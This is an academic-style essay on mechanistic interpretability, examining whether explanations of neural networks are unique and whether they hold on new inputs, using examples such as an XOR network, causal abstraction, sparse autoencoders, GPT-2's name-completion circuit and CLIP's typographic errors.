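
1. Researchers accept a mechanistic explanation when it passes certain tests, such as reproducing a network's behaviour or correctly predicting the effects of interventions.
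2. For the same network and the same behaviour, several incompatible explanations can pass those tests.
3. At most one of several incompatible explanations is true.
4. So passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is true.

The third premise follows from the meaning of "incompatible". The dispute is about how often the second premise holds and whether better tests would make it false.

### Identifiability

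Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the model allow only one value for it. If someone knows only that two suitcases weigh 40 kilograms together, the weight of each is not identifiable. Weighing one suitcase alone would solve the problem, but weighing both together on more accurate scales would not.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea of identifiability to mechanistic explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. On their account, an explanation states where in the network a computation happens and what algorithm the parts there carry out. Identifiability can therefore fail either because several circuits produce the same behaviour or because one circuit has several interpretations.

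Two explanations can also differ without conflicting. For example, a description of a processor's instructions and a description of its logic gates are compatible. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### A logic gate with two readings

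A tiny network can show both failures. Its task is XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3A+3B-1), \qquad y = 5h_1 - 2h_2$$

The output $y$ counts as on if it is above 0.5.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

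Anyone who wants to describe the hidden neurons as logic gates has to decide which activations count as on. If both 1 and 2 count as on for $h_1$, the neuron computes OR (at least one input is 1). If only 2 counts, it computes AND (both inputs are 1). The same choice arises for $h_2$. Two of the four combinations give a correct account of XOR:

- $h_1$ is OR and $h_2$ is AND, and the output is on when $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off.
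- $h_1$ is AND and $h_2$ is OR, and the output is on when $h_2$ is on and $h_1$ is off.

Both readings describe the algorithm "at least one, but not both", and both fit every number in the table. They are incompatible because they assign different jobs to the same neurons.

Suppose the network also contains an exact copy of each hidden neuron, connected to the output with the same weights. The output in the middle row rises to 2, and the outputs in the other two rows stay at 0. Someone could now delete either pair of neurons and the network would still get every answer right, so it has two circuits for one behaviour.

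An intervention can distinguish the two readings. When one input is 1, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$. The intervention then sets $h_1$ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. On the first reading, $h_1$ was already on, so the output should stay on. On the second, $h_1$ has just switched on, so the output should switch off. The actual output is $5 \times 2 - 2 \times 2 = 6$, which is on. Across all nine combinations of the three values of $h_1$ and the three values of $h_2$, the first reading always predicts the output correctly, while the second does so only for the three combinations that occur without an intervention.

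### Causal abstraction

Swaps like this are the central test in causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a network implements an algorithm. For the Mary-and-John task ("Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to"), the test goes as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable. Here the variable could record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the algorithm answers with the other name.
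2. Choose a map, $\phi$, from the network's activations to the variable. The map rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of coordinates, without losing any information, and assigns some of the coordinates to the variable.
3. Run the network on this sentence (the base) and on another in which the first person named is the giver (the source). Replace the variable's coordinates in the base run with those from the source run, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
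4. Make the same change in the algorithm and compare the answers. The variable now has the value "first", so the algorithm answers "John", and the network should too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the two agree. The simplest map leaves the activations as they are and assigns each variable its own neurons, as in the XOR example. A linear map can rotate the coordinates, so that a variable lies along a direction that combines many neurons. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

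### How many explanations survive in small networks

Swaps ruled out one of the two XOR readings, but they don't always leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched for explanations in two directions.

Starting from circuits, the researchers ran each part of the network on its own and found 85 that got every answer right. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit both the activations and the gates feeding into them. This gave 45,543 readings, or about 536 per circuit. Starting from algorithms, they listed 56 formulas equivalent to XOR and tested two of them by swapping activations between inputs. Both matched the network with perfect accuracy, and together they could be mapped onto it in 159 ways. The counts leave out trivial differences such as exchanging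 0 and 1, and the search for readings missed any gate spread over several neurons.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the networks grew from two neurons per hidden layer to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect arrangements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect arrangement. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, researchers found 3,209 circuits that could do the work of its last few layers.

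These numbers partly reflect how lenient the circuit test is. A part of the network passes if it can do the job alone, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. Deletion, which OpenAI's researchers also used, is stricter, since deleting a circuit changes nothing if a separate one can still do the job. The 159 arrangements are more worrying because they passed intervention tests. Some may be harmless, since a researcher can correctly locate a variable in either layer if the second just passes on a value from the first. But that wouldn't explain why two different algorithms both fitted perfectly.

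It is also unclear whether the problem is worse in large language models. They have far more neurons, which should make it worse, but they also perform far more tasks, which might make it less severe. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to four gates.

### Interchangeable neurons in language models

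In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons in pretrained language models. One example comes from Goodfire's essay on readable neurons. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but must first work out that the riddle involves Simba. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons connected with the film, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that no other group would do.

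Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions like this and tested three smaller models, each on the 10 or 11 questions it could answer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from asking the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

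A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

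However, the neurons' effects mostly add up, so these subsets look more like parts of a single mechanism than rival mechanisms. If each of 12 neurons pushes the model a little towards "Simba", many different subsets can be enough to produce that output. It would be a mistake to treat any one of them as the explanation.

A second experiment exposed a different mistake. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a very small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations barely changed from one question to the next. The model needed some signal from these neurons, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information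 about any particular capital.

### What unrestricted maps can fit

The most general result concerns the map in causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
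2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Its variables can go to separate neurons in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that no two inputs produce the same activations. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can use them to look up the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the third assumption lets the map convert the result into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the network does the task. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

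The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about those comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the Mary-and-John task and language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. They trained a reversible neural network as the map, and with it the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. The two smallest models never learned the task. The largest began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once that model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

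The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the Mary-and-John task, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one of three algorithms never scored much above 50 per cent with any map tried, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

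### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which changing activations along a single direction can produce exactly the expected answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate it with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

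The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the number from input to output.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the number lies along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, then replaces the value along that direction in the first run with the value from the second. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, just as if the direction carried the number. The output changed because the replacement turned a difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, into a change in the second, which is normally 0.

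Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. They replaced all the activations in a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little, using activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. This did not weaken the model's preference for the right name. But changing only one direction in the block, found by an automatic search, cut the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names by 47 per cent. Once they removed the portion of the direction that later layers ignore, the cut was only 13.5 per cent. Changing a direction in the model's running total of layer outputs more than closed the gap on average, even after the same removal.

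They also showed that changing activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common method of editing facts in a model's weights. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway, whether or not the model stored the fact there. This makes a successful edit weaker evidence of where the model stores a fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such pathways as ordinary facts about how networks represent things. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because changing the direction flipped the model's answer in only about 4 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that closes half the gap is important even if it rarely flips the answer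 alone.

The main technical complaint is that the check also rejects good directions. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the number. Wu and colleagues removed the ignored portion of that unit's direction, transferred the value from 5 into 1 again, and got 1.8 instead of 5. But they did not restore the shortened direction to unit length. With the length restored, the result is 5 for both this direction and the supposedly illusory one, because in a network with a single output the check reduces both to the same direction, $(0, 2, 1)$. So the toy network can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden units would swap the roles of the good and bad directions, and that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

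The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to control a model may not mind whether a direction was inactive before they intervened on it. But Williams and colleagues use a definition of a mechanism from the philosophy of science that refers to parts organised to produce a phenomenon. A pathway that is inactive whenever the model runs normally does not help produce its normal behaviour.

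### Dictionaries that depend on the starting point

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

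The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features in a model with 160 million parameters, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested. Even with nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Features found by several autoencoders tended to be easier to interpret, but many found by only one also had good descriptions. Dictionaries were more alike when the autoencoders were trained for longer or used an older design, and less alike when the dictionaries were larger.

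Different dictionaries needn't contradict each other, just as people can sort the same books by subject or by period. But the result counts against the hope that an autoencoder will list the features a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete or universal list of features.

A more basic worry is that autoencoders might find plausible features in a model that has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which words activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random copies scored about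 as well as those from the trained models.

The later layers of a trained model, however, contained features that responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, whereas features in a random model stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that each word or topic is already rare in text, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. If so, the autoencoders may have described the random networks correctly, and the mistake would be to treat a high score as a sign of learned computation.

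In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. One version, which kept every feature within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction, scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and did as well at changing specific facts in the model's output. This result is less damaging than it may seem, because training can still change a feature considerably within 37 degrees. When the directions were completely frozen, the autoencoder captured much less of the model's activity and was clearly worse at changing facts, though it was still about as good at picking out topics such as a person's profession.

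Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they generated the activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and could check the results against them. Three of the four standard designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, although all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The designs mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones.

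### Which replies meet which results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. The paper recommends that interpretability researchers routinely run their methods on randomised versions of a network as well, and report only results that stand out from those on the randomised versions. This would catch the scores that Heap and colleagues found misleading, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on the randomised one.

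The paper attributes that problem to two causes with different remedies. The first is that there is too little data to decide between explanations. This mostly affects probes and autoencoders, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. The second is that the network really contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behavior on its own. This mostly affects ablations and circuits, and the remedy is to intervene in more varied ways.

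Allowing only linear maps in causal abstraction largely answers the objection from Sutter and colleagues, because their linear maps did well only where the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which is one of the things researchers would like to find out. It also doesn't rule out the directions that Makelov and colleagues found, which were linear, or the 159 arrangements, which only assigned variables to neurons.

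A preference for simple explanations gives a more principled reason to reject complicated maps. If the map is part of the explanation, its length should count, and a map that works by looking up inputs may be as long as the list of inputs. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on several philosophical accounts of what makes a theory good, including the physicist David Deutsch's view that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. An account that could have fitted any algorithm equally well fails this test badly. But the two XOR readings are equally short, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity wasn't enough to identify a single explanation of their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation.

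Testing explanations against new interventions seems the most useful reply. Such tests separated the XOR readings and cast doubt on the idea that Yavuz's capital-city neurons carried information about particular capitals. New inputs also showed which maps had only learned particular names. Where a network contains several sufficient mechanisms, more varied interventions can show that rival explanations are parts of a single one. In the XOR network with duplicate neurons, deleting either pair alone does nothing but deleting both destroys the behaviour, so the correct account includes both. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Finer interventions, like the graded doses that Ahmad and colleagues used to study self-repair, might eliminate some of the 159 arrangements, though probably not all.

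Some defenders would accept all the explanations that remain. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. This is a good answer when the explanations describe a network at different levels, or when they agree on everything a user cares about. It works less well for whole-system explanations, which are supposed to predict behaviour on untried inputs. Explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different behaviour on those inputs, so researchers with two such explanations should look for an input where the predictions differ and run the network on it.

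## Whether an explanation holds on new inputs and in new settings

An explanation with no rivals can still fail on inputs that nobody has tried. This is the basis of another objection to whole-system explanation:

1. People want a whole-system explanation mainly because it should tell them how a system will behave in cases they haven't tested.
2. Researchers work out what the system's parts do from cases they have tested.
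3. A description that fits the tested cases may not fit the others.
4. So people can't rely on the explanation where they need it most.

The third premise is true of every empirical science, and engineers still rely on physics when they design a new kind of bridge. The objection needs the stronger claim that descriptions of networks often fail outside the tested cases without any sign that they have failed. How plausible that is depends on how the new cases differ from the tested ones. A classifier tested on holiday photographs might receive more holiday photographs, or it might receive a different kind of input, such as X-rays (a distribution shift). People might also build it into a larger system, where its next inputs depend partly on its latest outputs and how people respond to them.

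### What random tests can establish

For new inputs of the same kind, statistics gives an answer without anyone having to understand the system. Suppose the system fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ random tests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

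After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Researchers can test an explanation in the same way, by counting how often its predictions are wrong. But if they only wanted to know how the system behaves on more inputs of the same kind, they could test it directly, without an explanation.

The bound holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose that 2 per cent of the inputs in actual use are of a kind the tests left out, and the rest are like the tests. The system might fail on every one of the unfamiliar inputs, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2.1 per cent. Another million tests of the old kind would barely lower it. An explanation is therefore most valuable when the inputs change, and several experiments have examined whether explanations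 survive such changes. (Whether they transfer from one model to another is a separate question.)

### A neuron that changed its meaning

BERT is a language model from Google that can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, call these numbers neurons and looked for the sentences that gave each one its highest values. For neuron 221, the answer depended on where the sentences came from:

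| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Anyone who saw only the Quora sentences might have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

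Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random ten. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ten sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

The annotators found patterns just as often (82 per cent) for random directions, which mix many neurons. This suggests that the patterns came less from individual neurons than from how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and people see a theme in them. The annotators probably also read some patterns into the sentences, since they differed widely in how many they found.

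Cammarata might reply that the three themes share something nobody has noticed, like the V shape that united cats and cars, though that is harder to believe of the random directions. But the study is weaker evidence against recent work on neurons than its title suggests. The 768 numbers are the model's final summary of a sentence, whereas Cammarata and others at Goodfire studied hidden units inside the layers and traced their effects. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some relationships that held in all four datasets. For about 1.6 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily rarer as the neuron's value rose.

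### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, links the right answer to a multiple-choice question with that answer's letter. Smaller versions can't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 26 per cent when it has to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scores 68 per cent.

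Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads. The researchers found 32 heads and 13 blocks of neurons that together accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When they copied the activations of these 45 parts from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

The researchers then tried to describe the heads that pick out the correct letter. An attention head forms a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, and takes information from wherever the two match best. These heads match a query about the right answer to the key at one of the labels A to D, then copy that letter to the output. On ordinary questions, the heads did this as well as before when their queries and keys were reduced to three dimensions. The researchers guessed that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second item".

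If that were the whole story, the format of the list and the choice of labels shouldn't matter:

| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between the options instead of new lines | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | The three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the measure of prediction error) |
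| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did the task badly |

So the description was partly right. With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were smaller. This suggests the heads combine a general representation of list position with something specific to A, B, C and D.

The result for numbers is more worrying for anyone who hopes to predict failures. The description "position in a list" gives no reason to expect a model to struggle with the labels 1 to 4, although the researchers also had to reword the prompt for that test. They warn that the details their description omits probably matter for unusual labels such as "12CD".

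### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Interpretability researchers usually simplify a model before they describe it, often by reducing its queries and keys to a few dimensions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified models still match the original when the inputs change.

Researchers trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models gave the right answer every time on new sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly every time on unfamiliar arrangements, and about 75 per cent of the time on sequences with deeper nesting.

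The researchers then simplified the attention in the second layer. One version kept only the dimensions along which the queries and keys varied most in a sample of 1,000 training sequences. With just four dimensions, it made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost perfect, so judging the model by this version would have underestimated it. Another version attended to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. It matched the original except on the deeper sequences, where it did slightly better and would have made the model look more capable than it was.

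A few dimensions can capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or an even depth, and these are enough for familiar sequences. Unfamiliar sequences require finer features, which the simplification discards if they vary little in the sample. Anyone who accepts some error in exchange for a shorter explanation also faces this problem, because a description that is wrong on 1 per cent of the tested inputs may be wrong on a much larger share of a different mix of inputs.

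The size of the problem depends on the task. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to continue Java code, and simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original model did not clearly differ between ordinary Java functions and more deeply nested ones, but it was consistently lower on three other programming languages. This gap was largest when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on another language. Choosing the dimensions from more varied data might help, but someone would still have to guess which variety matters.

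### The circuit for completing names

GPT-2 Small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task provides a test of a complete explanation rather than of one simplified part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads and summarised what they do as an algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far.
2. Discard any name that appears more than once.
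3. Output the name that is left.

On ordinary prompts, the circuit alone produces 87 per cent of the full model's average gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. If the model uses the algorithm, it should make more errors on prompts that repeat both names, because no name would be left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause.

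This prediction of a failure succeeded, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The prediction was only roughly right. Under the algorithm, neither name should be favored when both appear twice, but the model still favored the correct one more than three-quarters of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how the model manages this. They ran the full model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average gap between the scores for the right and wrong names:

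| Prompt | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Two extra "Marys" | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A faithful circuit would have a ratio close to 1. On the altered prompts, the circuit does much better than the model it should explain. This happens because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing the signals along every path outside it with averages. Ordinary prompts never repeat "Mary", so the original circuit has no path that could carry a second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. The circuit detects only the second "John", suppresses that name and outputs "Mary". In the full model, several of the heads involved divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

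Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits the model uses on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads in each. The original circuit had 110 connections, and the new ones had 10 more for prompts with one extra "Mary" and 20 more for prompts with two. These larger circuits achieved just over three-quarters of the full model's score gap. The researchers conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well.

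That seems right for the list of heads but not for the algorithm. On their reading, a model following the algorithm should suppress the most frequent name, so it should answer "John" when given three Marys and two Johns. But the model favours "Mary". Someone could therefore know which heads matter, and roughly what each one does, and still predict the wrong answer.

The algorithm leaves out the order of the names, among other things. One head attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between the circuits for the two orders, even on ordinary prompts. Earlier research had not distinguished these circuits.

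### Whether mechanisms generalise better than correlations

Defenders can reply that an explanation based on a mechanism should hold on new inputs better than one based on a correlation, because a network's weights stay the same when its inputs change. Suppose researchers tested a vertical-edge detector only on photographs of houses. Its strongest responses might all be to door frames, so "detects door frames" would fit every test. But researchers could tell from the weights that it will respond just as strongly to a tree trunk or an X-ray with the same contrast.

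The failures so far are compatible with this reply, because each explanation depended on a particular sample of inputs as well as on the weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only top examples. Lieberum and colleagues and Friedman and colleagues both kept the dimensions that varied most in their samples. Wang and colleagues left out connections that didn't matter for one kind of prompt.

For a more direct test, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They asked whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs could reveal when the model was wrong on unfamiliar ones. Their most successful method builds on the swaps used in causal abstraction, and again relies on an intermediate variable, such as which of the two names is the answer:

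1. Take ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and swap activations between them to find the directions that carry the variable.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and record its activations along those directions.
3. Insert these activations into the model's runs on $k$ ordinary prompts.
4. Calculate how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

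Here $y_i$ is the model's answer in run $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the algorithm's, and each match counts as 1. A high score suggests the model processed the unfamiliar prompt in its usual way, so its answer is probably right. A low score is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes that don't use sparse autoencoders. They used five tasks and ten kinds of change, including typos and new symbols for multiple-choice options. The results below give the chance that each method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the price task, the model judges whether an item's price falls within a given range.

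| Task | Mechanism | Confidence | Probe on the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary prompts | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names, ordinary prompts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Names, different language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

On ordinary price questions the probe was the best of the three, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. The mechanism-based method's performance barely dropped, and it did best on eight of the ten kinds of change. This is the best support for the reply so far. The method does less well when researchers know only part of the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide than the method.

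However, this is a more limited kind of prediction than Kästner and Crook want. Someone has to supply the right algorithm for each task, and the method can evaluate an answer only after running the model on the new input. It could warn a user about a mistake, but it doesn't give developers a list of the situations that will cause mistakes.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules would give perfect answers on familiar data. From the models' attention patterns on that data alone, they could predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar data. But ablations showed that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted, so the correlation generalised well even though the obvious causal explanation of it would have been wrong. The correlation held across hundreds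 of models, but a developer with one large model has no such population to learn from.

Later research has not removed the difficulty. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting failures of generalisation a significant challenge for interpretability. Some newer work is also still small in scale. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) again uses GPT-2 Small and the Mary-and-John task.

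### CLIP and the label on the apple

Kästner and Crook's main example of useful prediction is CLIP's mistake about the apple labelled "phone". (In the picture The Decoder published, the label reads "iPod".) They say ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness. The example is much stronger if someone predicted the failure from the neurons that respond to both pictures and words than if they only used those neurons to explain it afterwards.

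The prediction that written words could fool CLIP came before the failure was confirmed, according to the list of contributions in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, Radford proposed trying to fool it with written words, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that this worked.

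It is less clear that the prediction came from the neurons. The team could have learned from CLIP's answers that it used text, and even someone who knew only that CLIP had learned from pictures paired with text might have suspected it. Another of the team's attacks depends more obviously on the neurons. OpenAI describes a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. The researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture. Few people would have thought of this attack without knowing about the neuron.

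In both cases, the researchers predicted a type of failure but not how often it would happen. CLIP doesn't always identify an object by the label stuck to it. Its answer depends partly on the descriptions it has to choose between, and people later found that better-worded descriptions made the error much less common.

### Systems in use among people

People can also make failures more common by looking for inputs that cause them. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a system with weaknesses like CLIP's to scan luggage for weapons. Random tests would offer little reassurance. Even if only one bag in a million would fool the scanner, a smuggler who knew how to pack such a bag could fool it every time. An explanation of the system might help the airport find the weakness first, but it could also help the smuggler.

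Prediction is harder still when a system acts over many steps. An AI agent's action changes its situation, other people and systems react, and the agent's next input depends on all of this. Suppose an explanation predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong prediction throws off everything after it. The chance of predicting 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and for 1,000 steps it is less than one in 20,000. Kästner and Crook concede that exact prediction in such settings is intractable. They present mechanistic interpretability as a complement to testing, which is compatible with helping people to anticipate some kinds of behaviour but not every action.

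A more radical argument is that studying an agent's internals gives no shortcut at all, because its behaviour is computationally irreducible. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future without going through all the steps in between. The Earth's orbit is not like this, since astronomers can calculate its position far in the future without simulating every moment. Some ecologists think that ecosystems are. The argument then goes as follows:

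1. An ecosystem's future depends on a huge number of local interactions, and its members keep creating new conditions for one another.
2. As a result, nobody can predict it in detail without letting it run.
3. Advanced AI agents and their environments will probably have the same features.
4. So the most efficient way to find out what an agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment.

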